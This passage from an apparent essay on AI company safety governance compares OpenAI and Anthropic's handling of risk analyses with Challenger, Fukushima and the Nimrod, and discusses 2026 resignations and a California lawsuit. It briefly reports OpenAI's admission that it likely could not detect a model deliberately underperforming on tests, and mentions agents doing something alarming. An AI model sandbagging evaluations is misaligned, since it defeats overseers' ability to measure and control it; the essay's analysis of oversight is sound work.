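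Power's prediction of defensive language is the hardest to judge so far. Threshold definitions are vague, but companies wrote many of them before anyone could sue over them. In Zhu's data, companies have not become more open about their revisions since California's law took effect in January 2026, though the sample is too small to say that the law had no effect. OpenAI has also published embarrassing details that a company concerned only with blame would have left out, including its admission that it would probably be unable to catch a model deliberately doing badly on a test. The lawsuit California filed in November gives Power's theory a better test, because it makes such admissions riskier. If he is right, the next system cards and incident reports should contain fewer specific admissions and more disclaimers.

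To tell whether evidence shaped a decision or only justified it, Feldman and March look at whether the company gathered it before or after deciding. OpenAI's risk analysis of GPT-6 Astra had an effect before the September announcement, because the company had already paused some work over its earlier doubts. The announcement itself looks more like a justification, since it confirmed the danger and approved the safeguards at the same time.

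### What people inside have reported

Former employees can sometimes tell which explanation is right, because they know who read an analysis and what happened next. Two departures in 2026 drew particular attention.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and stayed, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. The company's broader defence is Dario Amodei's argument that it can do more to raise safety standards from a leading position.

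Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism deserves weight because few people were better placed to see whether a safety report affected a launch. But it is directed at a whole culture, and does not identify a report that managers ignored or a decision that should have gone differently. OpenAI's answer is accurate, since the company had paused work in August and again in September. Both pauses came after its agents had done something alarming, though, so they are little evidence of how it treats a risk analysis when nothing has gone wrong yet.

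Coxon and Hubinger disagree about what a responsible person should do, but both take the danger seriously. In Holden Karnofsky's account of pressure at Anthropic to declare its models below a threshold, the people under pressure knew exactly what they were being pushed to conclude. Neither case fits well with Vaughan's theory of normalisation, in which people inside an organisation stop seeing a problem that would shock an outsider. Both fit her "culture of production" better, her term for the deadlines and budgets that shaped decisions at NASA.

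People who resign in protest are not representative of a company's staff, and those who stay have careers and often shares to protect. Dated internal documents would be more reliable than either group's recollections. Investigators had such documents for Challenger, Fukushima and the Nimrod, which is a large part of why those cases are well understood. The California lawsuit could eventually produce similar documents from OpenAI.

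### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers chose the three classic cases because all of them ended in disaster. The cases therefore show how organisations dismiss warnings that turn out to be right, but they can't be used to estimate how often dismissed warnings are right. For example, TEPCO's own 2007 estimate gave a 90% chance that no tsunami of 6 metres or more would arrive in the next 50 years, so an executive who ignored it would probably have retired with a reputation for sound judgement.

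Engineers at NASA and TEPCO were also dealing with dangers they broadly understood. They could test a rubber seal in the cold, and they knew that seawater ruins electrical equipment. Nobody knows nearly as much about how a much more capable AI model would behave, or how many people would try to use it to make a weapon. Some AI threat models will turn out to be wrong, and a company that sets one of those aside will have made the right choice. This lack of knowledge would also make the FDA's method hard to copy directly. The FDA can ask for a trial that counts how many patients recover, but an AI regulator would often have to settle for an indirect test.

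AI companies differ most from the other cases in the role of their leaders. In Vaughan's account, leaders misjudge a danger because of how information reaches them, and at Fukushima the estimate reached only a few executives for years. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warn about catastrophe, and say they keep developing AI mainly because they believe rivals would overtake them if they stopped. Better internal reporting would not change that belief, though it might have led OpenAI to stop its hacking tests in June 2026.
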